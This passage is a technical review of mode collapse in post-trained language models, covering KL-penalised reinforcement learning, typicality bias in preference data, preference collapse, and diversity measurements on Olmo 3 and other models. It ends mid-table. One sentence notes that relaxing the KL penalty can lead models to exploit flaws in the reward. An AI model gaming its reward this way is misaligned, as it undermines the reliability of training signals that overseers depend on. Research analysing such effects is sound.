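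Inverse probability scaling may offer indirect evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters. In Sinha, Elango and Liu's convergence proof, the quantity that steadily falls is the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional target, apart from a constant. FlowRL also has a broad target, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* says FlowRL uses reverse KL, and on HypoSpace it did no better overall than GRPO. The two methods have different targets and FlowRL must also learn a normalising constant, so KL direction is only one possible explanation.

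The two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the direction of the KL penalty can't broaden a narrow target, while their critics' better evidence concerns whether training reaches a broad one. None of these experiments holds the target fixed and changes only the direction. *SAGE* (2026), in its review of earlier methods, notes that relaxing or replacing the KL penalty can raise pass@k but often destabilises training, which lowers pass@1 or leads models to exploit flaws in the reward.

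### Which answers count as equally good

All three remedies depend on a judgement about which answers should have similar probability. MARA's user must choose a threshold, and setting it too low makes poor answers as likely as excellent ones. Inverse probability scaling requires a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same outcome. DMPO needs exact, checkable rewards, and its developers describe subjective tasks as an open problem.

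Someone who thinks reliability requires concentration can reply that these methods assume the hardest part of the problem is already solved, which is identifying the good answers and telling them apart. A program can list every valid causal graph with four nodes, but no program can list the good poems about autumn or decide whether two of them express the same idea. If a method treats every string as a separate outcome, a model can satisfy the objective with small changes of wording. Sinha, Elango and Liu accept much of this. They write that the effect of their method depends mainly on the reward function, the definition of an outcome and the safety constraints, and they warn that more diversity can preserve poor or harmful answers that the reward doesn't penalise enough.

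The reply shows that variety requires information, not that it conflicts with correctness. Ordinary reward maximisation also relies on an assumption about which answers are equally good. At a low β, a reward gap of 0.1 is enough to decide which answer the model favours, even if the reward model's scores are too noisy to support that distinction. In the WildChat test, MARA ignored such gaps among the highest-scoring answers in each batch, and its test rewards were still at least as high as GRPO's, so a rough threshold was good enough there. But in open-ended writing the scores ultimately come from human preferences, so the threshold itself may favour familiar text.

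## The view that human preference data cause collapse

A reward model learns its scores from people's choices between answers. If people regularly choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, the differences in reward between good answers will partly reflect familiarity, and training will favour the familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this bias is a basic cause of mode collapse, and that it would persist even if training were flawless and the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly.

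### Typicality bias

The argument starts from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, to rate easily read text as truer and better, and to accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe. Zhang and colleagues call the result typicality bias. To put it into a formula, they use the log-probability that a base model gives an answer as a measure of how typical the answer is. The reward then has two parts:

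r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y).

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum gives a target proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

With the bias, training raises the odds between equally useful answers to the power 1 + α/β, whereas without it those odds would stay as they were in the reference model. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, so odds of 2 to 1 become 64 to 1. Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of one sixth.

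The bias could therefore explain why a perfectly trained model would spread probability less evenly across equally good answers than its reference model does, which the objective alone can't explain. Among these answers, the bias always gives higher rewards to those that were already more likely under the reference model.

The formula uses the same model to measure typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, the reference is usually the SFT model, while the base model is a better guide to what is typical of human text. With the two models separated, the target distribution over equally useful answers is proportional to π_SFT × π_base^(α/β). It still gives conventional answers more weight, but its most probable answer may differ from the SFT model's.

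### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

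These values look like the 0.5 in the example above, but they measure something else. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the estimates use the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the exponent is 1 + α/(100β). With α at 0.5, the difference is large:

| β | Exponent if the bias acts on the whole answer | Odds of 2 to 1 become | Exponent if it acts on the per-token average | Odds of 2 to 1 become |
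|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 1.005 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 64 to 1 | 1.05 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 10¹⁵¹ to 1 | 6 | 64 to 1 |

The measured bias can still narrow a model considerably, because it also shifts probability between whole kinds of answer. Suppose a reference model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and the conventional ones are more typical by one standard deviation of the differences in HelpSteer. With Llama as the base model, a difference of that size multiplied the odds of winning a comparison by 1.42, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.35. At β = 0.1, the target then favours conventional stories by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33 to 1. So the evidence fits a strong pull towards conventional text better than it fits the sixth-power sharpening.

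Part of α may reflect quality rather than bias. Raters may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and that answer may also be the more probable one.

The team also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But most of these datasets lack separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better. GPT-4 labelled one of the four, UltraFeedback, so that result isn't direct evidence about people, although GPT-4 may well have learned human preferences.

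Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work, and instead propose prompting the model for several answers with their probabilities. Their data make it likely that the bias exists, but they don't measure how much of a trained model's collapse comes from it.

### Disagreement compressed into one score

Typicality bias requires judges to have similar preferences, but problems can also arise when judges disagree, as they often do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects with trained labellers in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

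Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the chance that judges prefer answer A to answer B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the judges' odds. If 70% of judges prefer A, the gap is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the odds of A in the KL-penalised target are (70/30)^(1/β). At β = 1, the model gives A 70% of the time, matching the judges. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so users would almost never see the answer that 30% of judges preferred.

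Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse, and they show that it can happen even when the reward model represents the judges perfectly. They put most of the blame on the reference model, whose own leanings multiply the judges'. The size of β matters at least as much, as the same 70/30 split shows:

| Reference model's share for A | Share for A in the target, β = 1 | Share for A in the target, β = 0.1 |
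|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |

The reference model can turn a majority view into a minority one at β = 1, but it has little effect at β = 0.1, because the reward gap then determines the outcome in every row.

In this account, the data bear little of the blame. The comparisons contain the 70/30 split, the reward model stores it as a gap of 0.85, and the split disappears only when training maximises the reward. The result therefore supports blaming the objective at least as strongly as blaming the data. However, developers can also distort the split earlier by keeping only the majority vote of several independent raters. With three raters, a 70/30 split becomes 78/22, and with 25 it becomes 98/2, so adding raters under this rule increases the distortion.

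Xiao and colleagues' proposed correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that the model maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The optimum is proportional to e^r(y), which gives 70/30 whatever the reference model's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues intend the method only for prompts without a single correct answer, since it would otherwise train a model to give a wrong date 30% of the time if 30% of judges believed it.

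The plain version produced garbled text, the usual risk of an entropy bonus without a KL penalty. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The team's fix applies the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

They tested the fix by comparing the language model's odds between pairs of answers with the reward model's. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 with OPT-1.3B. Llama's answers did not become more random, however, so matching a reward model's preferences more closely evidently does not ensure more varied answers. At the setting that gave 1.57, the answers' entropy was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under ordinary RLHF, and their average length rose from 108 tokens to 254.

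The pairs are also an awkward way to measure lost opinions. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer. They suspect that length is the cause, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. A model that recommends tea and coffee equally often would show the same imbalance if one recommendation were longer.

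### One reward for several groups

A 70/30 split in preference data may mean that everyone is torn, or that two groups want different things. A single score can't distinguish these cases. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) study the second case in *MaxMin-RLHF* and prove what they call an impossibility result.

Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their size. The distance between the parameters of this shared reward and those of a given group's own reward is at least

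ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from those of the other groups, and D limits the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. With two groups, the bound for one that supplies 10% of the data is nine times the bound for one that supplies 90%. From this they derive a minimum loss for each group when a model trains on the shared reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of the features.

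In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the shared reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than random guessing, when the other group was ten times as large. Accuracy for the other group stayed between 67% and 73%.

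Their correction learns several rewards and protects whichever group is worst off:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own users, and repeat until the assignments settle.
3. At each step of language-model training, find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the model to raise it.

On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the original in 57.8% of comparisons when judging by the majority's standards and 55.6% when judging by the minority's. With a single reward model trained on data mixed at ten to one, the figures were 56.0% and 45.0%.

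This is good evidence that a single reward serves minorities badly, but not that it narrows the output. If two equal groups have opposite tastes, the pooled reward is the same for both answers, and the KL-penalised optimum keeps both. The correction also doesn't necessarily produce variety. In a smaller test with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and Chakraborty and colleagues' model wrote short positive reviews. If no such compromise existed, the best way to protect the worse-off group would be to split the answers between the groups. With symmetric rewards, each group would get half, even if one were ten times larger. Preference matching would instead split the answers in proportion to the groups' sizes.

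### The Artificial Hivemind

If judges share a taste for the familiar, models from different companies should resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report such a resemblance in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and picked 100 that human checkers had confirmed to be open-ended. Using a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, they sampled 50 answers to each request from more than 70 models, 25 of which the main paper covers in detail. They used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the answers were.

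Individual models repeated themselves. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to describe a line of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

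Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so topic and format don't explain all of the similarity in that study. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown how varied those would have been.

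They also rechecked the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in 750 new answers from 15 other models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%. The description of two clusters was wrong, because many rarer ideas also appeared. But among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, so they were, if anything, more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so the example exaggerates the general problem.

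Models from different companies could give similar answers because they share training data. Jiang and colleagues mention common data pipelines and contamination by text that other models wrote, but leave the cause open. Typicality bias could produce the same similarity without either. Suppose two companies train base models on similar web text, and both models prefer the same one of two answers by 2 to 1. Independent samples from the two models match 56% of the time. If each company's judges sharpen the odds to 64 to 1, the samples match 97% of the time, even if the companies share no judges or post-training data. The similarity alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause.

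The study's human ratings are more relevant to preference data. Jiang and colleagues gathered 31,250 judgements on answers to 50 requests, with 25 people judging each item. Some people scored single answers from 1 to 5, and others compared pairs. The team compared the average ratings with three kinds of score: those from six reward models, those from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave the answers. All three matched the human ratings less well when the answers were close in quality or when the raters disagreed.

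A low β magnifies small errors in the reward model's scores for good answers. If the reward model scores one of two equally liked stories slightly higher, the trained model may write only that one, even though no judge preferred it for its familiarity or any other reason.

The drop in agreement is partly a statistical artefact, however, because correlations shrink when the items become more alike. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the average ratings have an error of 0.3, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings. In a subset where the standard deviation of quality is only 0.3, that correlation would fall to 0.71. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because it makes their average less precise. The study shows that reward models give little reliable guidance among comparable answers, but not that they perform worse there than would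 be expected from the noise in the ratings.

### Collapse without human judges

Human preferences can't be a necessary cause of collapse, because collapse also happens without human judgments, as in Cui and colleagues' RLVR runs. Some of the entropy lost in those runs may have come from removing wrong answers, but that can't explain the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' 1-or-2 task, where both answers were correct and earned the same reward.

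A defender could reply that different training methods collapse for different reasons, and that the bias matters most for jokes, stories and advice, where no program can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues take this milder position when they say that the bias makes algorithmic causes worse. Elsewhere they call it more fundamental than those causes, which their evidence doesn't support. In their own formula the bias acts through the ratio α/β, so the same bias narrows output mildly under a strong KL penalty and severely under a weak one.

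SFT raises a similar difficulty, since it learns from examples instead of comparisons and can still make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, a model's answers can be less or more varied than the human answers they should match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer in either case. Collapse is therefore not a general consequence of learning from human text.

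### What it would take to correct the judgements

More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the judges' preferences but would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the judges' taste for typical answers, and that this taste and the differences between judges persist as the dataset grows.

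A precise measurement of α would still be useful because developers could use it to correct the bias. Subtracting α ln π_ref(y) from the reward cancels the bias and restores the reference model's odds between equally useful answers. Subtracting (α + β) ln π_ref(y) instead makes those answers equally likely. Separating bias from quality is difficult, since an answer may be improbable because it is original or because it is bad. If the bias affects the raters' scores, those scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the correction needs outside evidence, such as expert judgements or separate ratings for correctness and clarity.

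Cheaper remedies change how training uses existing judgements. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of data methods, describes three. One keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting training pairs, another gives unusual answers more weight, and the third rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All three still need a way to recognise quality in unfamiliar text.

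Better judgements are expensive. Jiang and colleagues collected 625 ratings for each of their 50 requests. At that rate, the 10,000 prompts that GX-Chen and colleagues used for a small training run would need more than six million ratings. Collecting that many would still be possible, and nothing in the evidence suggests that accurate judgements would favour a single answer when many are equally good.

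Developers usually ask judges to compare single answers. Even if the judges are unbiased, these comparisons contain no information about repetition, however many people take part. A person who compares two jokes can say which is funnier, but can't object that every other user is getting the same joke. Judges who compared two sets of five jokes could take repetition into account, but they would have to read five times as much.

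## How much of the lost variety was error

The rival accounts all try to explain a loss of variety, but part of that loss may be the removal of errors rather than a defect, as in the ten-answer example. To measure that part in a real model, researchers have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones before and after training. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3, whose developers released the model at every stage along with its training data.

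### Three routes from one base model

The study compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. Twelve of them descend from the same base model by three routes:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples contained no reasoning and came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
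- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six models come from reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model, with different rewards.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from 15 collections, most with 500 prompts, and covered summaries, programs, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested values. The team deleted Think's reasoning before measuring, so the scores reflect only final answers. The main measure was the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. The table shows how each stage changed it, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

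| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

They attribute the different paths to the data. Two related teachers write alike, so a model trained to copy them loses diversity during SFT, leaving little for DPO to remove. More varied examples preserve some diversity, which DPO then reduces. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing only the data. The paths also differ in answer format and starting point, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model after that model's own SFT. Instruct's −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds. The Think round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's, and the Instruct round raised it to 62%. So SFT can restore some diversity to a collapsed model, whether because of the broader data or the retraining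 itself.

The paper's abstract attributes the collapse to data composition, but its discussion attributes only the timing and sharpness of the fall in diversity to data, because both routes end at a similar floor. Two routes are too few to establish a floor, and they share a base model, an SFT stage and a training recipe, any of which could explain the similar endings. The routes are also closer on average than on individual tasks. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, Think kept 30% of the base model's diversity and Instruct kept 45%. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, Think kept 52% and Instruct kept 35%.

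Karouzos and colleagues suggest that only changing the algorithm could raise the diversity floor, and one option they list is removing the KL penalty, as in RL-Zero. But Think and Instruct also went through reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and that training restored 4 points of diversity in one model and removed 5 in the other.

RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because most of its models learned little, and a model that training has barely changed will keep its variety. These models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, did learn its task well. It solved 67% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems that the base model mostly failed. Its answers were slightly more varied than the base model's overall (0.44 against 0.41),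 but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12).

The sampling temperature also affects the size of the losses. Olmo's developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and at the recommended settings its average diversity was 0.37 instead of 0.32. The study therefore probably understates how varied the base model can be. It didn't repeat this check on the post-trained models or test larger ones.

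### Answers without the reasoning

Think's reasoning might steer all 16 attempts towards the same answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an empty block, so the model had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 points on HumanEval, but on most tasks the variety of answers increased little or not at all. The team concludes that training built the collapse into the model's weights, and that suppressing the reasoning recovers no diversity on any task.

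Its own results for summaries contradict the last claim:

| Summaries of | Diversity, base model | Diversity, Think | Diversity, Think without reasoning | Win rate, Think | Win rate, Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 96% | 74% |

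The win rate is how often a language model preferred the summary to a reference summary. Diversity roughly doubled on all three tasks, but quality fell sharply. Much of the regained variety may therefore be bad summaries, which would make it a poor argument for dropping the reasoning. Stories were an exception, as their diversity rose from 0.20 to 0.25 while their win rate against the base model's stories fell only from 97% to 93%. Elsewhere, the test suggests that the reasoning step isn't what makes Think's answers alike, although Think had not been trained for this condition.

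### Right answers before and after training

On six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, the diversity of all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and Instruct, and the diversity of correct answers fell by 0.061. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 65% of the loss was lower diversity among correct answers and the rest was the removal of errors. The table gives this ratio for all six tasks beside the share that the paper reports.

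| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Narrowing, by division | Narrowing, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
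| MBPP (programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of figures differ most on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems. The paper's 38% there matches the share that the division leaves for errors, so the paper may have swapped the error and narrowing shares. The division gives a higher narrowing share for Think than for Instruct on each of the first five tasks. In both sets of figures, error removal explains most of the loss on HumanEval and little of it on IFEval, and narrowing explains more than half of the loss in mathematics.

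The two extreme results are the least reliable. The correct-only average includes a problem only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. On HumanEval, the base model's average therefore covers the few problems it could solve, while Instruct's covers nearly the whole benchmark. If those few are easy problems with one obvious solution, the average understates the base model's variety and therefore how much of it Instruct lost.

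IFEval probably errs in the other direction. It checks whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, and a base model can meet a word limit with useless text. Some of the lost variety counted as correct may therefore have been bad answers.

Measuring variety by embedding distance adds another uncertainty. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with their judgments overall, but only 0.43 on questions with a single right answer, where rewording makes no real difference. In mathematics, the variety worth having is in the method of solution. The study left mathematics out because the judges weren't proficient in it, so part of the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found there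 could be less varied wording rather than fewer methods.

Programs allow a stricter check because software can compare their structure while ignoring variable and function names. On MBPP, the structural difference between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think, so the narrowing went beyond wording. On HumanEval, the difference started at 0.59 and barely changed in Instruct, which fits the small share of lost variety that came from narrowing.

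The base model also had little variety to lose in mathematics. Its correct solutions to a GSM8K problem had a Vendi score of 1.7, meaning they were as varied as 1.7 completely different solutions. Most post-trained models scored between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that even this small loss matters in practice because it weakens majority voting, in which a system samples several solutions and returns the most frequent final answer. Voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think, at 93%, had little room to improve, so the better comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of the algebra problems at the first attempt. RL-Zero-Math, whose correct solutions were twice as varied, gained 15 points from voting, while Think without reasoning gained 7.

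But voting counts only final answers, so different routes to the same right answer can't help alone. The gain depends on how the model's correct answers are spread across problems. A model that is right half the time on every problem, with scattered errors, will get almost every problem right by voting, while one that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest will gain nothing. The comparison shows that the collapsed model repeats its answers more, including the wrong ones.

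### Variety among good outputs

A user who wants twenty usable ideas cares about the number of different good answers, which depends on both quality and variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure this directly and call it effective semantic diversity. They wrote 108 programming prompts that each describe a kind of input and let the model decide what to compute from it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they give the same output on every test. The score is the number of different valid programs among 32 attempts, divided by 32.

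By this measure, post-training increased variety. Base models scored lowest, and models with reinforcement learning scored well above those with SFT alone. But among only the valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did. They scored higher overall because they wrote many more valid programs.

This agrees with the Olmo 3 results on code, where training removed errors and also narrowed the range of valid outputs. The rise in the combined score doesn't show that the narrowing was necessary or harmless. A model with the preference-tuned model's higher validity and the SFT model's wider spread would have scored higher than either.

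Which model produces more distinct valid programs also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a base model writes a valid program 20% of the time and never repeats itself, while a trained model succeeds 90% of the time but chooses evenly among only ten programs. In 32 attempts, the base model produces about six different valid programs and the trained model produces nine or ten. In 320 attempts, the base model produces about 64 and the trained model still produces only ten. The pass@k crossover works the same way.

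Shypula and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 story prompts, with a language model scoring both the quality of each story and the similarity between pairs. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and its Tulu 3 descendants, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32 | 70 | 9.9 |
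| SFT | 59 | 60 | 19.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 89 | 31 | 18.1 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19.0 |

SFT nearly doubled quality and reduced variety only a little, so effective diversity doubled. DPO raised quality by half but also halved variety, so the user got no more different good stories than before.

The paper's summary statistics put preference tuning clearly ahead of SFT in creative writing, but its scores for individual models don't support this. In twelve matched comparisons between an SFT model and its DPO version, the DPO version had higher effective diversity in six and lower in six. Post-training didn't always beat the base model either. Meta's Instruct version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.0, compared with 9.9 for the base model.

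### Many answers folded into one

Most tasks where people want variety have no answer key. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among Olmo's 16 attempts fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in Think and Instruct. A language model rated the Think and Instruct stories above the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Nobody sorted the base model's stories into good and bad, so it is unclear how many good ones disappeared.

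Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that chat training removes little of value from models' answers to open-ended questions. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with its chat version on two sets of questions, one of yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and one of requests for advice, suggestions and general information. The chat model's answers to the same question shared more of their words (36% instead of 17% on the controversial questions), but they were far longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37. The researchers suspected that a single chat answer combined content that the base model spread over several answers.

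To test this, they took five base answers for each chat answer and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how fully the chat answer covered its information. Base answers with information that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat answer already said. The stances changed in the same way. The base model usually answered yes or no, whereas the chat model usually presented both sides, and did so consistently.

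Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer presents the range of reasonable views. If there are six useful ways to manage one's time, a reader gains more from a list of all six than from one picked at random. But if the model gave that list every time, a measure that compares whole answers would still count it as collapse.

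They also tried to make the base model imitate the chat model without any training. When the prompt included sample chat answers and a summary of the target answer, the closest of five base answers overlapped with the chat answer about as much as two chat answers overlap with each other (0.33 against 0.34 on the advice questions). These figures overstate the match, because the summary supplied some of the right words and the base model's score is the best of five while the chat model's is an average. The result still supports the view that this kind of alignment mostly selects from what the base model could already write.

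This is good evidence that similarity between answers overstates the loss of information in advice and explanation. It doesn't extend to requests for a single item, such as a joke or a random number, because one answer can't combine the content of several. GPT-4's ratings could also be biased toward the thorough, conventional answers that preference training rewards, in which case they would count an unusual but useful answer as unhelpful. Five samples are too few to reliably catch useful answers that appear once in a hundred. Lake and colleagues list the size of the models, the choice of two English question sets and the reliance on GPT-4 as limitations.

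An answer that gives both sides also hides how many people hold each view. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that when people's values differ, uniform outputs inevitably favour one part of the distribution. A balanced summary may be fair to each side but useless to a researcher who wants to simulate a population in which 70% say yes.

How much variety Olmo's answers lost on PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested values, depends on the measure. Embedding diversity fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct. Another measure uses a classifier to test whether answers imply or contradict each other, with a score of 1 meaning that implications and contradictions balance. That score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 in Think and to 0.95 in Instruct. The answers had come to resemble each other more in topic and wording than in what they claimed. Karouzos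 and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflect a range of views or an inconsistent model.

### Tasks that call for sameness

Because meaningful variety depends on the task, Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each. A question with one correct answer should get the same answer every time. Answers to a mathematics problem should reach the same result but may use different methods. An encyclopaedia question allows different factual perspectives, a request for advice allows different views, and a story can vary in plot, tone or setting.

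They tested what happens when a method for increasing variety ignores these types. They drew five answers to each of 344 prompts, sometimes with a general request for different or diverse answers and sometimes with a specific request that named the kind of variety the task allows. On questions with one correct answer, the general request produced about two different answers on average, at most one of which could be right. The specific request kept GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to a single answer. On mathematics problems, the general request did not produce different methods, while the specific one produced two or three.

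Jain and colleagues also argue that the trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both badly. When diversity was measured by vocabulary and quality by a reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much worse. With task-specific measures of both, the drop in quality almost disappeared. Neither result is decisive. A reward model may score answers lower just because they are unfamiliar, which would exaggerate the drop. The task-specific measure of quality was a five-point scale on which the answers fell between "good" and "very good", and it may be too coarse to detect a small drop. The drop was also more visible in smaller open models, which misidentified the type of task about half the time.

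The evidence from mathematics is firmer because it relies on an answer key instead of a judge. Asking for several methods in one response improved accuracy over ordinary sampling in four of the five models.

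## Whether the lost variety is still in the model

Jain and colleagues got their models to produce several solution methods just by asking, so the models still had those methods. If the same is true of jokes, opinions and random choices, mode collapse affects only the default answer. If not, post-training has removed variety that no prompt can bring back. A failed attempt to recover variety is less conclusive than a successful one. Suppressing Olmo 3's reasoning, for example, restored little variety on most tasks, but another prompt might have done better.

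### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues, who blame collapse on judges' taste for typical text, propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling:

1. The user asks for several answers in one reply, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. The prompt tells the model to sample from its full distribution, or only from answers whose probability is below some threshold, such as 10%.
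3. The model writes the answers and their probabilities.
4. The user keeps all the answers, or a program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
5. For a larger sample, the program repeats the request.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most likely reply to any request. When a user asks for a joke about coffee, that reply is one stock joke, but when the user asks for a distribution of coffee jokes, it is a range of jokes. Zhang and colleagues expect this range to resemble the one in the pretraining text.

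The researchers tested the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For creative writing, they collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. They also tried asking for five answers without probabilities. In a separate study, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Embedding diversity, one answer per request | Embedding diversity, plain list | Embedding diversity, list with probabilities | Human rating, one answer per request | Human rating, plain list | Human rating, list with probabilities |
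|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
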